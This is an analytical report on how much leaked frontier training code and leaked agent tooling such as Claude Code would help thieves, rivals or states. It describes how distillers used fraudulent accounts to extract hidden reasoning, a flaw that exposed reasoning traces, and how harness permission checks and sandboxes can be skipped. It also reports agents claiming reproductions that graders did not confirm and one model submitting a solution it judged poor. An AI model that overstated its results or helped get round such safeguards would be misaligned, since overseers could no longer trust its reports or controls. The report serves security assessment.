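These sums cover only the run that produces the finished model. Before it, a lab pays for experiments, generating training data, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Using documents published when two much smaller Chinese companies went public, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

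The final training run is also becoming a worse guide to the total compute used to develop a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, yet its spending on research compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

If around nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, someone with a finished recipe could skip much of that spending and pay mainly for the final run. This is the best argument for taking a leak of training code seriously. Denain and Wu make a similar point about companies that learn from the leaders legally, such as by reading published papers.

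Their own data only weakly support this. Companies that copy what works should spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the authors draw no firm conclusion. A follower may have to repeat many experiments anyway, because a recipe that worked on one lab's data and chips needs adjusting for another's. Even a builder who could skip every experiment would still have to pay for the final run.

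### The people

Mistral is a useful example of a smaller builder. Franzen reports that its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300. Mistral's run on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips comes to about 6 million chip-hours. If each chip does the work of two or three H100s, that equals 12 to 18 million H100-hours, around 4% of the Grok 4 figure.

Mistral, an established company with 300 researchers and a modest cluster, built one of the best open-weight models, but it still falls short of the largest labs' best models, which anyone can already pay to use. Mistral published a blind comparison of programming answers in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 in 78% of cases. Leaked code might narrow that gap, but a thief starting from nothing would first have to build an organization like Mistral.

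Leaked code doesn't include the researchers' know-how. It will also depend on the lab's own cluster, storage and internal services, so outsiders would have to replace or rewrite those parts before anything ran.

### AI agents as readers and operators

Rebuilding a model from its code may now take fewer specialists, since NDTV reports that AI agents can search even a monorepo as dense as OpenAI's. If agents can also run the code they find, a thief with enough chips might need only a handful of people.

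The AI-assisted rewrites of Claude Code show that agents can handle a large codebase. But Claude Code runs on a laptop, so anyone can quickly check whether a rewritten version works. Training code is harder to check because some faults appear only on a large cluster, perhaps weeks into a run.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether agents can run unfamiliar research code. It tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, the agent had one result to reproduce and a fixed budget of chip time. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and to 15% when there was no code.

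A thief with leaked training code would be in a similar position to the study's agents when they had a paper's code but not its weights, except that the agents could also get the data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 9 of the 33 papers in that group, compared with 4 of 33 where it had to write the code itself. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be luck, but other results also suggest that code helps. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent used the authors' starting script, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of the 33 papers with code but no weights.

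In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent implemented the method but didn't check any of it against the paper's numbers. Agents reported success 128 times, but the grader, a separate language model that examined the logs and outputs, confirmed only 73 reproductions. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their chip time, so a lack of computing power was rarely the problem. If an agent wrongly reports that its code works, the mistake wastes a few dollars in an experiment like this, but it could waste months of a thief's work on a frontier run.

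The experiments were also tiny. The largest budget was 96 H100-hours, and one of 48 attempts at papers with that budget succeeded. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs over three million times as much chip time. The study did not test whether agents can keep 100,000 chips working together.

On the other hand, the study probably understates what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and gave each agent one attempt per paper with a very simple harness. They also had no human team try the same papers, so some failures may be due to problems with the papers. But the agents may have seen some of the released code during training, which would inflate their results.

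*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions from two papers that were unpublished at the time. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Such agents would be more useful to a thief than these rejections suggest, because following a stolen recipe takes plenty of engineering but fewer new ideas than research does. The thief would still need judgement whenever the recipe had to change to suit different chips or missing data.

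Training also suits agents because a program can score every attempt by measuring how well the model predicts text. The same paper mentions Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small model to get a better score. A builder could have agents tune leaked code this way on small models, but at full size each attempt costs too much for that kind of trial and error.

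A thief also wouldn't have to show the stolen code to an AI company. Salunkhe and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on their own cluster, where no provider could see what they were using it for.

Agents therefore probably reduce the number of specialists needed to rebuild a model, and the reduction will grow as they improve. They do not provide chips or missing data, so they mainly help people who already have both.

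### What each type of actor could do

A lone amateur or a criminal group could not rebuild a frontier model, though either could download an open-weight one for free. The $1 million that RAND assumes a major criminal group would spend on one operation would buy 500,000 H100-hours, about 1/700 of the Grok 4 run. A threefold efficiency gain would raise that to 1/230. The group could afford to have agents read the code, since the runs in *RECLAIM* cost about $12 each, including chip time, but it would not have enough chips to run that code. Hijacking other people's cloud accounts would not solve this, because even with the efficiency gain the group would need 100,000 chips for seven weeks, and their owner would almost certainly notice.

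An insider who leaves with the code could not rebuild the model alone either. Their know-how would be most useful to an employer that already has the chips.

A smaller AI company could get some benefit. On Mistral's 4,000 chips, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about four years, or 16 months with the threefold gain. Such a company would do better to use the leaked methods in a smaller run, or to apply the lab's reinforcement learning to a model it already has. That could produce a better model than it would have built otherwise, though the model probably wouldn't match the original.

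Rival frontier labs have everything they need to rebuild the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount. The estimates range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The 100,000 chips in the example would be 16% of SpaceXAI's total and 6% of OpenAI's, although both companies also need chips to serve their users.

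A rival like this is unlikely to copy the whole model, since it has strong models of its own, but it could adopt any methods that work better than its own. Having more chips does not guarantee a better model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, says he believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model. That is an outsider's view, but it shows how a company with plenty of computing power could still want another lab's methods.

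Among states, China has the clearest means to rebuild a model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the country's computing power. The first, based on chip supply, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including access to Western cloud services. The second, based on demand, is 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of what China had, which implies a total closer to 2 million. On any of these totals, 100,000 chips is 5% or less.

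Those chips are spread across many companies and uses, and some are Chinese designs. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, so it expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips when they can get them. Code written for an American lab's hardware would need a lot of rework to run on Chinese chips. AI agents could save time on that rework, and China's AI companies have the engineers to supervise them.

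A Chinese company with state backing could therefore probably train a model of Grok 4's size using stolen code, if the state helped it gather enough chips in one place. The final run would take about five months, and the company would also need time to adapt the code and replace the missing data. The leading state-backed hacking groups could not do this on their own, because the $10 million that RAND assumes for one of their operations would pay for about 1.4% of the run. The most capable states can commit up to $1 billion to a top priority, which would cover the run, but a state without a large AI industry would still have to find the chips and the people.

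## How much are secret training methods worth, and for how long?

For a rival company with enough chips of its own, the value of leaked training methods depends on how far ahead they are of the methods it already uses and how soon it would have found them anyway.

### The case for guarding methods as closely as weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2023 memo had warned OpenAI about Chinese infiltration, made the first full public case for protecting secret training methods in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays he wrote after leaving the company. He argued that people had begun to see the need to protect weights but were neglecting algorithmic secrets, which mattered at least as much. He estimated that better methods had contributed about as much to AI progress as additional computing power, and that each year they roughly tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve.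 He thought that if American labs kept their secrets, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, raises the same concern. In the story, Chinese intelligence steals methods from the leading American lab all the time, but stealing the weights takes a much more complex operation.

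The reasoning behind both works is that if a method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, every chip does the work of two. A Chinese company with 50,000 smuggled chips could then train a model that would have needed 100,000 with its old methods, and would have the same advantage on its next one. US export controls limit how many chips the company can get but not how well it uses them.

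A leak can also spare a thief some of the experiments that take up much of a lab's research spending. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released, which came to about $500 million for 2024. Comparing that with reports of the company's spending left $4.5 billion in other research spending, not all of which went on experiments. Denain and Wu add that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money.

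Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of that goes to serving users, but a tenth of it would equal OpenAI's 2024 budget for research compute.

Aschenbrenner's range depends on a long lead. If methods improve threefold per year, a lab needs a lead of about two years for a 10-fold advantage and about four years for a 100-fold one. The value of a leak therefore depends on how fast methods improve and how long a lab can keep them secret.

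### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the compute, it counts as a threefold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, compares the published estimates. Two studies put the gain at 3 times per year, another at 6 and another at 16. The author's best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

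Estimates vary so widely because labs rarely publish how much compute they used, and models soon score so high on a test that it can't be used to compare them. Researchers often fit a trend line to only a handful of models, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Even careful studies can be wrong. One earlier paper assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could have distorted the result, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. None of the studies fully covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

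It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from algorithms. A gain of 10 times per year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms don't look that different. The author suspects that better data explains much of the gain, since developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models.

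*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, reports an experiment that compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with OLMo-2's to the gain from replacing a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens with a much larger, better filtered one from 2025. Changing the data helped more, but Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

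Leaked code would give a thief only some of the gains from data, since it includes the filters and recipes but not the text.

### How much compute explains

If most of the difference between models comes from compute, secret methods are worth less than Aschenbrenner believes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

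log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period term measures progress across the whole field. The developer term measures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

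Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other term can be converted into a compute multiplier with the formula 10^(term ÷ 0.79). The term for the last period in the sample, from mid-2024 on, is 0.69. Shared progress since the first period, which ended in September 2023, therefore raised the log-odds as much as 7.5 times the compute would.

Compute dominates among the best models. The top model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the top model of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The researchers split the rise of 2.5 in log-odds as follows:

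| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |

The negative figure means GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to what is typical for OpenAI, than Llama 2 did relative to what is typical for Meta. OpenAI's advantage over Meta is equivalent to a little more than twice the compute, while the actual compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

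Training methods matter more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 over the period. Companies also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

Mertens and colleagues count more than code as "secret sauce". They include good datasets and teacher models, which are stronger models whose answers are used to train smaller ones. This broad definition probably explains much of Microsoft's figure, because Epoch AI's post cites the company's Phi models as a prime example of training on synthetic text. Efficiency also varies within a company. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between models near the top and bottom of the efficiency range, so even the lab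 that invented a method cannot count on getting its best result every time.

The study's estimates are very uncertain for the labs whose secrets people worry about most. OpenAI's developer term is equivalent to about 10 times the compute of small developers, but the sample has so few OpenAI models that the margin of error runs from roughly a fifth of small developers' compute to more than 500 times as much. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

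For many of the proprietary models, the researchers also had to rely on a website's estimates of training compute. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch's public record. Compute remained the dominant factor when the researchers left out every model that relied on the website's estimates, but this removed large proprietary models, which matter most here. The researchers also excluded reasoning models.

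The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 also differs from the one that matters to a thief. Llama 2 is a 2023 model trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for GPT-4.5, a 2025 model. A rival lab wants to know why another company's model beats its own when both have similar numbers of chips, and compute can explain little of that gap.

Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability, as two models in Epoch AI's data show. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 as much. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Even so, Moonshot caught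 up within seven months on far less compute, and nobody has suggested that it used xAI's code.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A method can also be worth more to a large lab than to a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. When the researchers added other studies' estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total gain was still less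 than a factor of 100.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage increased with compute. Extended to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains were:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
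- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and amount of data
- 2.6 times from everything else

The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, because the gains multiply, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea further, describing an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a thief short of compute would gain nothing from a stolen method until he had more chips. The paper overstates the evidence when it treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the LSTM results to compute budgets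 more than 100,000 times larger than any they had tested. They say that small errors in the slope could change their totals, and that better settings might have narrowed the gap between the two designs.

A criminal group could benefit from both of the big changes. The experiments were small even compared with what such a group could afford. At the chip speed and price used earlier for Grok 4, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, over 50 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. But the group wouldn't need a leak, because Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and its AI lab DeepMind published the better balance in 2022.

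Labs now publish less, and their newer methods may need more compute. Epoch AI's post gives the example of training a model to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4. It also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5: many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A small developer cannot afford to find out which ideas work at large scale. A company about to build a much larger model could learn this from a leaked repository, which might save it several expensive training runs.

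For a small group, the more useful secrets would be in post-training. The group could apply a leaked method to an open-weight model, since someone else has already paid for that model's large-scale pretraining. It would still need suitable tasks and graders, and enough chips to run a large model many thousands of times. How much a group could gain this way is unknown, since estimates of progress are weakest for post-training.

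### What a four-month lead is worth

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long training methods stay exclusive, because anyone can use an open-weight model once its developer has caught up. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

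If methods improve by a factor of r per year, a lead of m months is equivalent to having r^(m ÷ 12) times as much compute. With r = 3 and a lead of four months, that factor is the cube root of 3, or about 1.4. A company that stole the methods could get as much from $1 billion of compute as it would otherwise get from $1.4 billion.

The table applies the formula to other rates and longer leads. The rate of 60 times per year is deliberately extreme, slightly above the likely range given in Epoch AI's post.

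| Lead | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.2× | 3.9× |
| 8 months | 2.1× | 3.3× | 4.6× | 15× |
| 12 months | 3× | 6× | 10× | 60× |

A four-month lead would do little for a criminal group. Even at the extreme rate, its $1 million would buy only what $3.9 million would buy without the lead, which is less than a hundredth of the cost of a training run like Grok 4's. The lead could help a rival lab a good deal. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and a 1.8-fold gain for SpaceXAI would cut that ratio to about 1.6.

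The advantage also runs out quickly. A training run of Grok 4's size takes nearly five months on 100,000 chips, and the thief would first have to adapt the code. By the time the new model was ready, open-weight developers might have caught up with the methods used to train it. Leaked code contains only the methods the lab had at the time, so it becomes outdated. The constant theft in *AI 2027* would be worth much more, because the thief would get each new method soon after the lab did.

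The formula assumes that open-weight developers catch up by learning the same methods, but they may instead use better data or train on a stronger model's answers, while some of the lab's methods remain secret for years. The four-month figure also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a benchmark of furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Applying that factor to the four-month figure would make the lead nearly eight months. The same analysis warns that test results may also overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open-weight models may run them badly.

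Another reason to think the lead is longer for an unreleased model is that Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. A lab's newest methods go into models that it may still be testing or may never release, and its repository may contain work on the model after that. If a lab finishes a model six months before the public sees it, and open-weight developers need another four months to match it, the lead is ten months. At 10 times per year, a ten-month lead would be worth about 6.8 times the compute, compared with 2.2 times for a four-month lead. The six months are only an illustration, because nobody outside the labs knows the real gap. But if the anonymous employees are right that their companies' internal models are far more powerful than the public ones, the four-month figure is too low for the secrets that matter most.

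### Distillation as an alternative

A company may not need a lab's methods to get a stronger model's abilities, because it can distil those abilities from the model's answers. Epoch AI's post cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The post also notes that distillation lets a developer reach the stronger model's level with less compute but does not by itself take the developer beyond that level, as better training methods can.

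Distillation is common and doesn't always require millions of questions. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, drew on more than 300 scientific papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

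American labs say that Chinese companies do this secretly and on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax had the most exchanges with Claude of the three, at 13 million, according to Denain and Wu. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers later accusations. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign in which more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts over two days to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

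DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information and reported in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. If that is true, the two companies got much of the benefit of OpenAI's methods within weeks of Astra's release in September, without seeing its code.

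It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to make Kimi K3. Researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions later compared models' reasoning on 90 questions and found that Kimi K3's was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But they wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* The US government attributes much of China's progress to distillation, while sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also contributed.

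The dispute now centres on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out while working out an answer. Labs usually show users only a summary, because the full text includes mistakes and corrections that another model could learn from. In October the security company Xint disclosed a flaw that had let it recover the full traces from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had fixed the flaw three days earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale distillation, but did not report training a model on the traces.

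*Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI, describes a test of how much the full traces add. OpenAI trained copies of the same model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies learned from the exact reasoning, and others from what an ordinary user sees, including the summaries. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests at first. After further reinforcement learning, they were ahead only when the models could use the most computation tested, and the other copies did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hidden reasoning therefore seems to help, but a company can also learn a lot from ordinary answers.

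Distillation also creates some of the danger people fear from leaked code. OpenAI warns that a distilled copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, so it might help with a cyberattack when the original would refuse. For a criminal group, training an open-weight model on a few thousand answers is far more realistic than using a frontier lab's pretraining methods.

Labs are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. It also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic says its own measures have cut the data that rivals harvest by about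 90% to 99%. These are the companies' own figures, and attackers will adapt. Rivals already cannot distil a model that a lab has not released. If the defences hold, they will also find it harder to learn from public models, which would make stolen training methods worth more to them.

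## Does leaked agent tooling make models more dangerous in the wrong hands?

Stolen training methods are useful to only a few organisations, but almost anyone can run agent tooling on a laptop. The leaked Claude Code files contain no model, so their danger depends on how much more an available model can do with them than with the tooling people already had.

### How agent tooling works

A language model can write a command but cannot run it. The harness carries out what the model writes, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent simply as a model plus a harness. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, traced how this works in the source of version 2.1.88, the one that Anthropic leaked. Their example is a user who asks Claude Code to fix a failing test:

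1. The harness assembles everything the model will see, including its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's notes on the project and the conversation so far.
2. It sends all this to the model on Anthropic's servers.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to run the test and see the error.
4. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and may ask the user to approve it.
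5. If the rules allow the request, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
6. The harness calls the model again with the longer conversation. The model might now ask to open a file, change a line and rerun the test. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no tool request.

The conversation grows with every round, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (200,000 tokens for older Claude models and 1 million for the Claude 4.6 series). Before each call, Claude Code can shrink the conversation in up to five ways, starting with those that take the least computation. It replaces oversized tool outputs with references, trims old history, compresses individual tool results, and shows the model summaries of long stretches while keeping the full record on disk. If the conversation is still too long, the model writes a summary of it and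 continues from that.

Claude Code keeps memory between sessions in plain text files that the user can read and edit. Files named CLAUDE.md hold instructions at four levels, from a policy for everyone on a machine to one person's private notes on a project. Claude also writes its own notes. A model later scans the headings of the memory files and picks up to five that are relevant.

The model can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which runs the same loop in a separate conversation. A sub-agent might read dozens of files to find out how a program handles logins, then return only a summary, which keeps the main conversation short. This is expensive, since a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

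Permission checks determine which requests the harness carries out. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, and the harness prompts the user about anything the rules don't cover. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of these prompts, so Claude Code can also use a second model to screen requests and run commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. These measures protect users from an agent's mistakes. An attacker running the tool on their own machine could remove most of this protection without the source code, because Claude Code has a mode that skips most of the prompts.

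### What the Claude Code files revealed

The loop is short. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by outside developers that only about 1.6% of the code deals with the AI's decisions. The rest handles supporting tasks such as permissions, context management and error recovery.

Much of what was new to outsiders concerns running a large commercial service. One comment in the code records a January 2026 experiment on whether a summary request should reuse the stored copy of the main conversation. Without reuse, the system had to process the text again for 98% of these requests. Knowing this could save money for a company that serves many users, but it would hardly help someone planning an attack.

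The files also showed what Anthropic's staff could use. Of up to 54 built-in tools, 19 are always available, and the others depend on feature flags, the user's set-up and whether the user works at Anthropic. For example, staff could run sub-agents on remote machines, while outside users could only run them locally.

The unreleased feature most relevant to misuse is KAIROS, an agent that keeps working in the background. When the user has sent nothing new, the harness prompts the model at intervals, and the model either acts or waits. The model acts more independently when the user is looking at something else. Liu and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic had enabled KAIROS for anyone. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, also mentions Auto Dream, which consolidates memories, but relies on press reports for it.

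An agent that works unattended for days would be useful to a criminal hacker. But the basic mechanism of KAIROS is a timer that sends a prompt, and a competent programmer could add one to any harness. Its more elaborate parts, which control cost and keep the agent from annoying the user, matter less to a criminal hacker.

### How much tooling adds to the same model

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether models perform better in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own general-purpose tooling (METR, 2026). It measured performance by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals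 before the highest-rated one is carried out.

To see whether the differences could be luck, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR's own Triframe may therefore have been better than Codex, although neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

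METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check on the work, while its tests ran without a human. In the transcripts, for example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once stuck to a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR also describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and it used GPT-5 rather than a version that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are now about a year old.

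Barbaste and colleagues offer weaker evidence pointing the same way. Mini-SWE-agent is a harness of roughly 100 lines, yet its reported scores on a well-known set of programming problems are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. Each harness's developers tested their own product, with different models and at different times, so this shows only that a tiny harness can perform respectably.

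Other tests show enormous gains from tooling. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
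| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better using the adapter with reasoning turned off than using the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. In the official harness that OpenAI examined in July, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising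 the history instead raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect with Astra. Strands Agents claims an even larger effect, with its open-source harness raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is weaker evidence because it is a vendor's figure for its own product.

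Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Readers would have credited the new model with improvements that came partly from the tooling.

METR's results and ARC Prize's are compatible because they measure different changes. ARC Prize compared a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning with one that retained it, in games where the model had to learn from experience. METR compared one working harness with another, mostly on tasks where an agent can also save its work in files. A model without a working memory performs far below its ability, but once it has one, further refinements to the harness seem to add much less.

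The big gain was therefore available without the leaked files. Any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can turn on the two settings, and ARC Prize publishes its test code. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips can see all its reasoning and keep it in the conversation.

None of these tests measures hacking, fraud or any other misuse. A direct test would give the same open-weight model the same hacking tasks in Claude Code, in an open-source rival and in a 100-line loop. Without one, the leaked code's effect on attacks can only be inferred from programming tasks and games.

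### What people could already use

OpenAI and Google had already published the source code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, their counterparts to Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues studied four harnesses from major AI companies and seven open-source harnesses from other developers. Of the first four, Claude Code was the only one they had to study from a copy circulated without Anthropic's permission.

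Claude Code is not clearly ahead of these. Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven parts and name the most elaborate version of each. They pick Claude Code for its range of tools and its sub-agents, Codex CLI for its permission and safety system, and both Codex CLI and Gemini CLI for memory. They don't test which harness works best, and METR's results suggest that a more elaborate one is not always better. Still, a criminal who wanted a sophisticated harness had several to choose from.

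Anyone who preferred to write their own harness could also find instructions. Barbaste and colleagues include a 90-line starter harness and 18 design recommendations in their paper. They also describe another group's system that starts from a bare harness and improves it automatically. Its improvements carried over from one family of models to another.

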